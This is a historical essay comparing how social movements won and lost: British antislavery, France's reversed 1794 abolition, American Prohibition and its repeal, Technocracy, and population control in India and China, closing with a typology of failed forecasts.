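Wilberforce stopped bringing bills after 1799 and began again in 1804. By then the politics had changed, mostly through events the campaigners had little to do with. The union with Ireland in 1801 had added 100 Irish MPs, many of them sympathetic. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so abolitionists could present their cause as patriotic. Haiti's independence in 1804 weakened the old argument that France would take over any trade Britain gave up. The Commons passed a bill that year, but the Lords put it off. In 1805 the Commons rejected the bill by seven votes, after merchants had lobbied the Irish members hard and several regular supporters had stayed away because they thought it would pass. It was the eleventh failure in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

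James Stephen, a lawyer close to Wilberforce, then suggested that the government forbid British subjects to supply captives to the colonies of France and its allies, rather than attack the whole trade. Pitt had died in January 1806, and the new prime minister, Lord Grenville, was a firmer abolitionist with more influence in the Lords. The attorney general introduced the bill as a government measure. Wilberforce deliberately said nothing in the debate, and other abolitionists avoided discussing the evils of slavery. The bill passed the Commons by 35 to 13 and the Lords by 43 to 18.

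The argument worked because planters and slave merchants had different interests. Liverpool merchants lost business if they could not sell enslaved people to foreign colonies, while planters in old British colonies such as Jamaica competed with those colonies and gained if they ran short of labour. Two MPs with West Indian interests had already backed a similar ban in 1794. The share of the trade that the 1806 act removed is uncertain, and Anthis and Anthis report estimates of one quarter and three quarters. Whatever the true figure, ministers could now say that much of the damage to trade had already happened.

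Grenville introduced a bill for full abolition of the slave trade in the Lords in early 1807. The Lords backed it by 100 to 36 and the Commons by 283 to 16. An opponent in the Lords had warned in 1806 that £100 million of property was at risk, but the government put the slave trade at only a fifty-fourth of British exports. The bill received royal assent on 25 March, as the king was dismissing the ministry over a different issue.

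The new law held partly because planters who could no longer import captives wanted to stop their foreign competitors from importing them. They joined the abolitionists in asking the navy to enforce the ban. Parliament made slave trading a felony in 1811, after fines had failed to deter it. When the peace treaty of 1814 allowed France to resume its trade for five years, abolitionists collected more than 750,000 signatures in little over a month. Britain then used loans, treaties and a naval squadron off West Africa to press other countries to end their trade. The risk of capture seems to have cut the trade from the patrolled regions by about 75 per cent. Suppression cost Britain around £12.5 million directly, and perhaps another £16 million indirectly. These measures institutionalised the movement's aims, embedding them in bodies, laws and budgets that could continue without mass support.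 A later government that wanted to bring the trade back would have had to recall the squadron, abandon its own treaties and overcome opposition from planters as well as abolitionists.

### From the trade to slavery itself

The abolitionists' main prediction, that slavery would wither once the slave trade stopped, was false. Some planters took slightly better care of the people they held, to raise the birth rate, but the enslaved population of the British Caribbean still fell from about 775,000 to 665,000 by the early 1830s. Falsified predictions have badly damaged other movements, but this one gave campaigners a reason to start again, probably because their case had rested on the wrongness of slavery and not on the forecast.

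Veterans of the movement and younger recruits founded a new society in 1823, with the words "mitigation and gradual abolition" in its full name. Within a year or so it had 230 branches and had sent Parliament 777 petitions. The Commons passed a set of reforms, including limits on the use of the whip, and left the colonial assemblies to carry them out. The assemblies mostly ignored them, which probably did more than any pamphlet to convince moderate politicians that gradual reform would not work.

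Women's societies rejected gradual abolition early. Elizabeth Heyrick published *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* in 1824, and in 1830 the Birmingham women's society threatened to withhold its yearly donation until the national society dropped gradualism. There were more than 1,200 antislavery groups by 1831. At the end of that year, enslaved people in Jamaica began the largest revolt in the history of the British colonies and burned over two hundred plantations. Officials warned that the army might not be able to contain another. The Reform Act of 1832 then changed the electorate, and the election that followed roughly halved the number of MPs with West Indian interests. About 200 candidates pledged to support emancipation, and one adult in seven signed a petition for it.

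These came within about eighteen months of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The economic historian Robert Fogel thought the bill would have passed even without the new electorate. He gave most weight to aristocrats who hoped to placate the public and protect things they cared about more.

By 1833 the West India lobby had largely given up on saving slavery and was fighting over how much compensation slaveholders would get. The Slavery Abolition Act passed by 206 votes to 89 in the Commons and 31 to 16 in the Lords (Anthis and Anthis). Parliament paid £20 million, roughly 40 per cent of the national budget, to slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The act also required most of those people to work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for 45 hours a week, for up to six years. Half a million women petitioned against apprenticeship. Parliament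 shortened the term, and apprenticeship ended on 1 August 1838.

Heyrick believed that enslaved people should receive reparations before any planter was compensated. Paying only the owners was unjust, but it probably helped the law to last. Abolition was clearly a displacement goal, because it ended slaveholding altogether, but compensation gave the owners an interest in seeing the act pass. The American brewers shut down by Prohibition in 1920 received no compensation and had every reason to fight for repeal.

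Ten years after the campaign began in 1787, its original demand, a ban on the slave trade, was still unmet. After fifty years, the ban had been in force for three decades and apprenticeship had a year left to run. The original committee dissolved in 1807 and the society founded in 1823 ended in 1838, but campaigners founded the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society in 1839, and it survives today as Anti-Slavery International.

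### Why France's first abolition failed

France's revolutionary government abolished slavery in all its colonies in February 1794, decades before Britain did. Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it for good until 1848.

The French decree abolishing slavery in 1794 was mostly a response to an emergency. Enslaved people had already taken up arms in Saint-Domingue, Britain and Spain were invading the colony, and France needed the rebels on its side. French abolitionists had made little progress when Clarkson spent half a year with them in 1789, and they never built anything like the British petition campaigns. The planters received no compensation and still hoped to recover their property. The decree never took effect in Martinique because British troops held the island. When Napoleon concluded that slavery would make the colonies profitable again, there was no elected majority,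 organised public or foreign treaty to stop him.

In Saint-Domingue, the people freed by the decree had an army. They defeated Napoleon's expedition and founded Haiti in 1804. Abolition survived in the one large French colony where the people it freed had the power to defend it.

The comparison is imperfect. Britain banned only the slave trade in 1807, while France tried to abolish slavery itself in 1794, during a war and a revolution. The two countries also differed in so many other ways that nobody can isolate one cause. A wartime motive can't explain why the French decree failed, though, since the British act of 1806 had one too. The difference that most likely mattered is that an existing movement backed Britain's war measure and could turn a temporary advantage into a general law, then monitor its enforcement. The French abolition of 1848, which lasted, did compensate slave owners.

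### Was abolition bound to happen?

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain would have abolished slavery for economic reasons even without the campaign. In his account, the West Indian economy had been in decline since the American Revolution, abolition became convenient as the islands mattered less, and the campaigners were a minor force. If he was right, advocates can learn rather little from the campaign.

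Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had destroyed a thriving business. By his figures, slavery mattered more to the British economy in the decades around 1800 than at any time before or after. Mullen reports that historians now agree almost universally with Drescher that the decline came only in the nineteenth century. The 1790s were boom years for sugar, so the great petitions of 1792 came when the trade was highly profitable.

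Part of Williams's argument holds up. Sugar prices fell sharply before the vote of 1807, and one MP estimated that the colonies' net income had halved since 1796. He opposed abolition and wanted help for planters, so his figure may exaggerate the fall, but a sugar glut would have made new captives less valuable and weakened resistance to abolition. By 1833 West Indian profits really had shrunk, but emancipation was still expensive for Britain. According to Fogel, consumers paid 48 per cent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four of slavery, which also counts against the abolitionists' claim that free labour would be cheaper.

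Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) examines why Britons organized against slavery at all, after decades in which many had disliked it and done nothing. Brown argues that defeat in America made them anxious about their country's moral standing, and that opposing the slave trade became a way to restore it. American independence also removed about half of the empire's enslaved people from British rule, and their owners from British politics. Had the Americans stayed, the West Indian planters would have had allies in Virginia and the Carolinas. Brown concludes that the movement might easily never have formed.

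The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that if abolition depended on an unlikely movement, then slavery could have survived into the industrial age, and small groups can sometimes change a civilisation's values for a very long time.

The evidence for contingency is strongest for the date the slave trade was abolished. A few more votes in 1796, or a ministry that fell a month earlier in 1807, could have moved the Commons' decision by years, and at the rate of the 1790s each additional year of the trade meant tens of thousands more captives. The evidence is weaker on whether Britain would have had an antislavery movement at all. In *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, Huzzey (2019) studied who called the public meetings behind the petitions in Plymouth, and found that antislavery arose from a growing number of local religious,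 political and economic institutions. Those institutions would have existed without Clarkson or Wilberforce. They made some kind of mass campaigning likely, but they do not explain why so much of it targeted the slave trade rather than, say, wages or the vote.

MacAskill's larger claim, that slavery might have lasted indefinitely, is the hardest to test because there has been only one wave of abolition to study. Slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years", in Fogel's phrase, and then almost every government outlawed it within about a century and a half. Early measures elsewhere give limited evidence that a common cause was at work and that abolition would have come without the British campaign. Denmark decreed an end to its slave trade in 1792, every northern American state had legislated against slavery by 1804, and the United States banned the import of captives at almost the same time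 as Britain. But these places had much less at stake than Britain did, and Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic had been reading each other's pamphlets for years. Later abolitions were not independent of Britain either, because after 1807 it paid and persuaded other countries to act against the trade and boarded their ships. It is reasonable to think that the British campaign brought abolition forward by decades, but much harder to know whether abolition would otherwise have come at all.

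## American temperance: a constitutional victory reversed in fourteen years

The American temperance movement won a national ban on alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and lost it through another amendment in 1933. The movement began about a century before the ban, with clergymen, business leaders and reformers who thought Americans drank too much and asked them to drink less. By the mid-1820s preachers such as Lyman Beecher were urging people to give up alcohol altogether. Campaigns to collect personal pledges of abstinence had disappointing results, and in the 1840s the movement turned to the law.

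### The Maine laws

Maine banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks on 2 June 1851. A dozen more states passed similar laws within four years, according to American Heritage's *The First Prohibition Law*. Neal Dow, the mayor of Portland who had campaigned for the Maine law, then harmed it by breaking it on a technicality over a stock of liquor and ordering the militia to fire when a crowd came to smash the bottles. Maine repealed the law in 1856, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts, but soon reinstated it.

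The dates collected by Beienburg, in *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924*, show what became of all 13 laws.

| Date | States still dry, of the original 13 |
|---|---|
| End of 1855 | 13 |
| End of 1858 | 7 |
| 1880 | 3 |
| 1906 | 1 |

Seven states had lost the law by 1858, counting Maine, which restored it that year. No other state lost it before 1868. The reversal rate within fifteen years of the first law was therefore 54 per cent, or 46 per cent if Maine counts as a survivor. Kyvig writes in *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979) that all these laws were gone by the end of the 1850s, but Beienburg's dates show seven in force in 1860.

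Only three of the thirteen laws (23 per cent) lasted until 1880, whereas more than 40 per cent of the narrowly passed ballot measures described earlier survived for decades. The sample is small, and the laws were hardly independent, because the states were copying one another in a single burst of enthusiasm. Public opinion also wasn't the only cause of the losses, since courts struck down the laws in New York and Indiana.

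A second wave in the 1880s did little better. Kansas and the two Dakotas adopted prohibition, and Iowa and Rhode Island tried it again, but by 1906 only Kansas and North Dakota, of these five states, still had it.

### How the Anti-Saloon League won

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, campaigned only against alcohol and drew most of its support from evangelical Protestant churches. It endorsed candidates of either party who would vote for prohibition, whatever their other opinions. In a district that splits 5,100 to 4,900, the result changes if 101 voters switch sides, so a small bloc that voted on one issue could put pressure on both candidates. The older Prohibition Party had run its own candidates and never got more than a small fraction of the vote.

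The League also had elite support. Many employers thought sober workers would produce more and have fewer accidents. John D. Rockefeller gave the League $350,000 between 1900 and 1919, although well over 90 per cent of its donations were under $100.

In November 1913, with nine states dry, the Anti-Saloon League called for a constitutional amendment. A simple majority in Congress could repeal an ordinary law, and drys feared that the liquor industry and a growing number of immigrants who drank would eventually win that majority. Repealing an amendment would take two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, and it had never been done.

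Liquor taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue, which gave the government a strong reason to leave the industry alone. The Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 weakened that reason by allowing a federal income tax. The Anti-Saloon League had promoted the amendment, according to the National WWI Museum and Memorial. When opponents of Prohibition asked during the 1917 debate in Congress how the government would replace the liquor revenue, supporters pointed to the new tax.

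The House gave the prohibition amendment a majority in December 1914, but not the two-thirds it needed. The 1916 elections brought in more supporters of prohibition, and in April 1917 the United States went to war with Germany. Brewing and distilling used grain that the army and the allies needed, and many of the big brewers had German names. Brewers had also financed the German-American Alliance, which had been involved in pro-German activities since 1914. Kyvig notes that brewers and distillers failed to defend each other, partly because some brewers expected a ban on spirits alone and thought it would bring them customers.

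The Senate approved the Eighteenth Amendment by 65 to 20 in August 1917 and the House by 282 to 128 in December. Some opponents in the Senate had insisted on a seven-year limit for ratification, confident that ten more states would never join the 26 that already had some form of prohibition. Enough states ratified it in thirteen months, and it became part of the Constitution on 16 January 1919 and took effect a year later. The owners of breweries and distilleries had that year to sell their businesses and received no compensation.

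The voting record suggests that prohibition had popular support and was not imposed by a well-organised minority. Kyvig counts 23 states that held referendums on statewide prohibition in the five years before ratification. In 18 of them, majorities of 52 to 76 per cent approved some version of it. But only half of the states that went dry before 1920 banned alcohol completely. Many of the others still allowed beer and wine, or let people order spirits by post for their own use.

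### How the law lost its support

The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" and left Congress to define them. The Volstead Act of 1919, which the League's lawyer Wayne Wheeler drafted, set the limit at 0.5 per cent alcohol. That limit outlawed beer and wine, which surprised many people who had expected to lose only spirits. The American Federation of Labor, the main union body, had asked Congress to exempt beer of 2.75 per cent.

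The *Literary Digest*, a magazine that ran enormous reader polls, asked about the law in 1922 and again in 1930. Kyvig reports the results:

| Preferred policy | 1922 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep prohibition | about 38% | 30.5% |
| Allow beer and wine | about 40% | 29.1% |
| Repeal | 20.6% | 40.4% |

The magazine's sampling may have been biased, so the trend is more reliable than the levels. Still, nearly four in five respondents in 1922 wanted either to keep prohibition or only to loosen it. Congress could have legalised weak beer by an ordinary vote, since the Supreme Court had confirmed its power to define "intoxicating". According to Beienburg, the League called any such change "nullification" of the Constitution. This probably lost the League support among people who wanted only to loosen prohibition, and by 1930 they had begun to move towards full repeal.

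Governments never paid for the enforcement that a law as strict as Prohibition required. By its opponents' figures, enforcement cost the federal government about $36 million in 1928, after deducting fines, while Americans spent around $2.8 billion a year on illegal drink. Customs agents admitted that they seized only 5 to 10 per cent of the liquor crossing the Canadian border. The states were supposed to share the work, but Maryland never passed an enforcement law, New York repealed its own in 1923, and Montana, Wisconsin and Massachusetts had done the same by 1930.

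Prohibition filled the federal courts. Federal criminal cases rose from 20,432 in 1916 to 85,328 in 1929, and nearly two-thirds of the 1929 cases were for prohibition offences. Judges held "bargain days", when defendants pleaded guilty in return for a light fine or short sentence. The federal prohibition bureau dismissed almost 1,300 of its employees for misconduct between 1920 and 1928. The government acknowledged 286 deaths during enforcement, and its critics estimated about 1,000. Kyvig takes most of these figures from pamphlets by the law's opponents, who left out other possible causes of crime, but the court figures came from the Justice Department.

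Meanwhile the League was losing strength. Churchgoers gave less money because they thought the battle was over, according to Westerville Public Library's *The Unraveling of National Prohibition*. The head of the League's New York branch went to prison for crimes involving its funds, and Wheeler died in 1927.

### The defection of the rich

Brewers had the most obvious reason to fight for repeal, but after 1919 most gave up and switched to soft drinks, ice cream or cheese, or went out of business. William Stayton, a former naval officer with no money in liquor, led the main opposition group, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment. He objected to putting rules about personal habits in the Constitution. For years his association had little effect. At first it refused donations from the liquor trade, and several of the candidates it endorsed disowned it publicly.

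Its prospects improved in the mid-1920s, when very rich men who had once favoured prohibition joined it. Henry Joy, a retired president of the Packard car company, had belonged to the Anti-Saloon League with his wife. Then he discovered that his servants were making wine and beer for everyone in the household except the couple. Federal agents also raided his boathouse twice, the first time for eleven bottles of a watchman's beer. Joy wrote, "I made a mistake. I was stupidly wrong."

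Pierre du Pont, who had run both the Du Pont chemical company and General Motors, had also approved of the amendment. In 1925 he wrote to the federal prohibition commissioner and to his own plant managers to ask how the law was working. The commissioner replied that the whole country was dry except Detroit. The managers described bootlegging and worsening conditions, and du Pont believed them. He was also angry that the government had destroyed an industry, though not his own, without paying its owners. Dighe finds in *Pierre S. du Pont and the Making of an Anti-Prohibition Activist* that most business people seem to have passively approved of prohibition at first, and that a great many ended up fighting it.

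Du Pont and his allies took control of the association at two meetings in December 1927 and January 1928. They set up a research department that printed over a million pamphlets, and newspapers reported its findings as news. Prohibitionists said these men only wanted lower taxes. There was some evidence for this, since Du Pont's brother Irénée had said that a liquor tax could save General Motors $10 million a year. But Kyvig shows that the defectors had complained about crime and federal power for years before they campaigned on tax.

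Another convert, the Republican organiser Pauline Sabin, founded a women's repeal organisation in 1929. Politicians had assumed that almost all women would defend prohibition. By the end of 1931 Sabin's group claimed 400,000 members, more than the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, and by late 1933 it claimed 1.5 million.

Defection alone did not make repeal achievable. In 1928 Herbert Hoover, who defended prohibition, won the presidency with 58 per cent of the vote, and wets won only 19 of the 56 congressional races in which the association took sides. Early in 1929 Congress raised the maximum penalty to five years in prison, and wets could not get a third of the Senate to vote against it. An observer who coded the amendment as a lasting success ten years after ratification would have been as wrong as one who judged British antislavery a failure in 1797. There were already warning signs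 in the states. In November 1928 three in five Massachusetts voters called for repeal, four years after a bare majority had approved a state enforcement law.

### The Depression and repeal

Supporters of prohibition had spent the 1920s crediting it with the boom. Irving Fisher, an economist at Yale, claimed that it had added $6 billion to national income. That argument worked against them once the economy collapsed after October 1929. The association calculated that liquor taxes at the old rates would have raised over $850 million in 1928, almost as much as the tax on individual incomes. A legal industry that paid taxes and hired workers looked attractive to a government that was short of money and had millions of people out of work.

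In 1932 the two parties took sharply different positions on prohibition, which Kyvig says tied the law's fate to the election. John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had been among the League's biggest donors, came out for repeal that year. The Democrats, who had promised repeal, won. Congress sent the Twenty-first Amendment to specially elected state conventions, and lawyers allied with the association had already drafted the bills that states needed to set up the conventions. The amendment took effect on 5 December 1933, less than ten months after Congress proposed it.

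The Depression probably did more than the association to determine when repeal came. But opinion was already turning before the crash, so strict prohibition was in trouble either way. Without the Depression, Congress might well have legalised beer and left the amendment in place. The defectors' main contribution was to have a respectable organisation and a worked-out case for full repeal ready when the crisis came.

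### How much Americans drank

Illegal alcohol sales weren't recorded, so economists infer consumption from its effects. The best-known estimate is in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991), which used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that tend to rise and fall with drinking. It found that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-prohibition level at the start of prohibition, then rose to 60–70 per cent over the next several years. Consumption was still at about that level just after repeal, and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-prohibition level.

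Each of these indicators has problems. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how keen the police are to make them. Deaths from cirrhosis fall soon after people stop drinking because the liver partly recovers, but they can take years to rise after drinking resumes. Cirrhosis figures may therefore make the period of reduced drinking look longer than it was.

Americans almost certainly drank less in the early 1920s than before the war, but how much of the fall was due to prohibition is uncertain. Drunkenness arrests had been falling since 1917, and deaths from alcoholism fell during the war. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that prohibition had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking, perhaps because the ban made alcohol more appealing or because bootleggers' costs were low. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*,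 compared states and found that state bans did very little, while federal measures before 1920 may explain part of the earlier fall in cirrhosis. They concluded that national prohibition did reduce cirrhosis deaths, by 10 to 20 per cent.

Americans also changed what they drank. Beer is bulky and hard to hide, so smugglers and bootleggers preferred spirits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites figures showing that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and that of spirits by 270 per cent. The association estimated that in 1930 beer consumption was three-quarters lower than before the war, while wine consumption had doubled and spirits consumption had risen by 10 per cent.

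### Promises and results

Prohibitionists had promised less crime, poverty and disease. Charles Stelzle, a Presbyterian minister, argued in *Why Prohibition!* (1918) that drink accounted for half the work of police courts, jails, hospitals, almshouses and asylums. On the day the ban began, a federal official responsible for it predicted that the liquor traffic would be over in six years. In the sixth year, agents confiscated almost 38 million gallons of illegal drink.

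The promise to reduce crime failed most clearly. By 1930 federal prisons held nearly twice as many people as they had room for. The promise to reduce poverty is harder to judge, because prohibition caused neither the boom of the 1920s nor the slump that followed. But prohibition's supporters had credited it with the boom, so they could hardly refuse to count the slump against it.

Prohibition partly fulfilled the promise of less disease. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* calls it both a success and a failure, and quotes a commission that found less problem drinking, fewer cirrhosis deaths and fewer hospital admissions for alcoholism in the early years. The gains later shrank, and by 1928 the death rate from alcoholism was 5 per 100,000, close to its level before prohibition.

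Historians who argue that prohibition was less of a failure than people remember rely mainly on those health gains. The law also had majority support in much of the country when it passed, and it reduced drinking for a time with very little funding. Starrett, a blogger, writes in a review of two histories of the period that the country was "drier than opponents remember, but wetter than supporters wanted". Critics reply that some of the improvement came before 1920, that drinkers switched to stronger and sometimes poisonous liquor, and that the profits went to criminals. The defenders are right that people did not simply ignore the law, but drinking and arrests both rose through the 1920s, so it is hard to believe that prohibition would have worked with more time.

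### What survived repeal

Repeal returned alcohol policy to the states. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) points out that the political concessions needed to pass repeal led states to lift their restrictions unevenly. Oklahoma stayed dry until 1959 and Mississippi until 1966. Other states licensed sellers or sold liquor themselves, and many let towns and counties vote to stay dry. Dozens of counties still ban alcohol sales.

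The men who led the repeal campaign also wanted strict state control of alcohol. Pierre du Pont's plan would have banned selling liquor by the glass to keep saloons from returning. Fifty years after ratification, no state had full prohibition, but the idea that governments should tightly regulate who sells alcohol, where and when had survived.

Repeal also damaged efforts to reduce harm from drinking. Many Americans took repeal as proof that laws could not improve drinking habits, and the country largely ignored its alcohol problems from the 1930s to the 1960s.

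## Technocracy and population control: two movements whose forecasts failed

The Technocracy movement of the 1930s and the population-control movement of the 1960s and 1970s relied more on fear than Prohibitionists did, who promised that their law would do a great deal of good. Using charts and growth rates, Technocrats forecast economic collapse, and population campaigners forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve. Both forecasts were wrong. Technocracy lost its influence within a few years, but population control shaped policy in India, China and much of the developing world for decades.

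### Howard Scott and the price system

Howard Scott claimed to have studied in Europe, but he had no formal higher education. In 1919 he formed the Technical Alliance, a group of engineers and scientists in New York, to measure how much energy American industry used and wasted. The group broke up in 1921 before finishing its survey, and Scott spent the rest of the decade explaining his ideas around Greenwich Village.

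Scott used "the price system" to mean any economy in which people buy and sell goods for money. He argued that it could work only while goods were scarce and took a lot of labour to make. He said machines were now replacing workers faster than industry could find new jobs for them, and people without wages could not buy what the machines made. Borrowing might cover the gap for a while, but debt would outgrow output. For example, if debts grow by 5 per cent a year and output by 2 per cent, debts double in about 14 years and output in 35, so borrowers eventually cannot repay.

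The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't imply the collapse. Creditors write off bad debts, new industries hire workers laid off by old ones, and governments can spend when households can't. In 1932, though, nearly a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and it was easy to doubt that any of this would happen.

Scott wanted to replace money with energy certificates. Engineers would add up the energy available for producing goods and services and issue every adult certificates for an equal share. A coat that took twice as much energy to make as a pair of shoes would cost twice as much. Nobody could save, lend or sell the certificates, so there would be no debt. One weakness of the plan is that things can differ in value even when they take the same energy to provide. A front-row theatre seat takes no more energy to provide than one at the back, so the engineers would have needed another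 way to decide who sat in front.

The scheme also required uniting North America in a "Technate" run by the engineers. Few movements have had a clearer displacement goal, since this one would have abolished banks, private companies and elected governments.

### Six months of fame

In 1932 Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, joined Scott in forming a Committee on Technocracy. Columbia's name helped Scott's charts get coverage in newspapers across the country by that winter. The attention also led people to look into Scott's past. According to *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline*, former colleagues at Columbia quickly announced that they had nothing to do with him.

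Scott tried to answer the critics on 13 January 1933 in a nationally broadcast radio speech from a New York hotel. The speech was vague, confusing and full of jargon, and brought more ridicule. Rautenstrauch had meanwhile discovered that Scott wanted engineers to have complete control of society, and the committee broke up that month.

Scott then founded Technocracy Incorporated with the geologist M. King Hubbert. Others set up a rival Continental Committee on Technocracy, where disputes became so bitter by 1936 that the movement split permanently. Similar ideas still attracted people after Scott's humiliation. The Utopian Society of America, which drew on Technocracy, claimed over 500,000 members in 1934, mostly in Los Angeles, but collapsed in 1935 in a quarrel over its leaders and finances.

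Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal offered deposit insurance, public works and pensions to the same anxious public, without abolishing money or elections. Unemployment had fallen to about 14 per cent by 1937. Ten years after the speech, Canada was just ending a ban it had imposed on the movement in 1940 because it suspected that Technocrats opposed the war effort. Fifty years after the speech, Technocracy Incorporated still existed but had no influence on policy, and it had produced no lasting law or agency.

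The failed forecast can't explain the first and worst of these losses. Scott lost Columbia's support in January 1933 because he could not defend the forecast and people no longer trusted him. Yet the forecast seemed more believable then than ever, because the price system looked close to collapse, and by March Roosevelt had to close every bank in the country. The recovery later made it very hard for the movement to get a second hearing.

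### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in *New Scientist* in 1967 that vast famines would come between 1970 and 1985. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* says the *Washington Post* reprinted the article in March 1968, and a senator praised it the next day. The head of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, urged Ehrlich to write a book. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist who warned about population growth* says Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote *The Population Bomb* in "three weeks of evenings", and it sold 3 million copies.

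The forecasts in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* were unusually easy to check. Its 1968 prologue, reprinted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in famines in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich later offered an even-money bet that England would not exist in 2000.

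| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million people in the decade |
| The world death rate rises substantially | It fell |
| An even chance that England is gone by 2000 | England is still there |

The first forecast was too high by a factor of fifty or more. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) compares 29.7 million deaths in large famines in the 1960s with 1.1 million in the 2010s, a fall of 99 per cent in the death rate. That comparison exaggerates the progress since Ehrlich wrote, because most of the 1960s deaths came from the famine caused by China's Great Leap Forward, an attempt at forced industrialisation, which had ended by 1962. But the record of the 1970s alone is enough to refute Ehrlich's forecast.

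Birth rates also fell much further than he expected. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*).

### Who paid for population control

Governments and foundations were funding population control well before Ehrlich's book. John D. Rockefeller 3rd, whose grandfather had helped finance the Anti-Saloon League, founded the Population Council in 1952 to support research and family planning. India started a national family-planning programme the same year, and the Ford Foundation became a major funder of both. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told the United Nations that less than $5 invested in population control was worth $100 invested in economic growth. In 1967 the UN set up a trust fund for population work, which became the UN Fund for Population Activities two years later.

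Ehrlich gave these programmes a mass audience and made them seem more urgent. Kovarik (2026) notes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that the UN's first environment conference, in 1972, listed population growth, pollution and underdevelopment as its top concerns. The Club of Rome, a European think tank, issued similar warnings that year in *The Limits to Growth*.

The Catholic Church opposed artificial contraception, but population control threatened no large industry. The movement's backers also had little to lose. Donor governments spent only a small share of their aid budgets on it, and the people it harmed most were largely poor, lived in other countries and had no say in the policy.

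Some supporters of population control were willing to use force. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacks a scientific journal for praising Ehrlich as a "visionary" without mentioning that he wanted the United States to help India with compulsory sterilisation by sending helicopters and surgical instruments. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* says that his emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. That seems likely, but officials in India and China had their own reasons and plans, so it is hard to say how much his influence mattered.

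### India and China

Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in India from June 1975 to March 1977. Officials set sterilisation quotas, and local administrators met them by withholding pay, permits and housing from people who refused. In some villages the police rounded men up. Doctors performed about 2.7 million sterilisations in the year to March 1976 and 8.3 million in the next. An official inquiry recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Voters voted the government out in March 1977, and sterilisations fell below a million the following year.

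China introduced its one-child policy in 1979–80. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces much of its design to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had met European researchers working on models like the Club of Rome's. Song's team calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. In 1983, at the height of enforcement, Chinese clinics performed about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. The one-child limit lasted until the end of 2015.

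Most of the fall in China's fertility came before the one-child limit, although the government has credited its birth policies with preventing 400 million births. Chinese women were having nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1978, after a campaign that urged, and often pressured, couples to marry later and have smaller families. India's fertility has since fallen to about two children per woman without another sterilization drive as large as the one in 1976, so force on that scale was evidently unnecessary.

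International support for population control continued despite the failed forecasts and the abuses. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and the minister in charge of China's programme.

### The turn at Cairo

At a UN conference in Cairo in 1994, 179 governments agreed that population policy should serve the health and rights of individuals. They rejected coercion, moved away from targets for the number of births, and gave new weight to girls' education and women's ability to decide for themselves. Women's health advocates had campaigned for this for years, many of them from countries where governments had forced contraception on people. India dropped its national targets for contraceptive use in 1996, but China kept its limits on births for another two decades.

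Cairo has some of the marks of capture, because the movement's goals changed as well as its leaders. Campaigners who thought the old programmes abusive, including women of the kind the movement had once treated as a problem to manage, gained influence over the UN fund's money and purpose. A supporter of population control in 1968 might well have called this a takeover, although most people would call the result an improvement.

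Ten years after *The Population Bomb*, the movement had its own UN agency and China was preparing the strictest birth limits in history. Fifty years after the book, the agency was still operating, but with a different purpose, and China had ended its one-child policy. Several governments now worry about too few births. Donald Trump has called himself the "fertilization president" (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

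### Four kinds of failed forecast

When a predicted disaster does not happen, critics usually say the forecaster was wrong. The forecaster can offer other explanations, and sometimes one of them is true.

- Wrong: the date passes, and the disaster isn't on its way. You say the milk will be off by Friday, and it turns out to be powdered.
- Early: the disaster comes, but later than forecast. The milk goes off on Sunday.
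- Unfalsifiable: the forecast has no date or measure that could show it to be false. You say the milk will go off eventually.
- Averted by action: the disaster would have come if people had not acted on the warning. Somebody heard you and put the milk in the freezer.

A good example of a wrong forecast expired last month. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past estimates of world population:

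N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. DeGeurin gives the actual population as about 8.3 billion.

| Year | The formula | Actual population |
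|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
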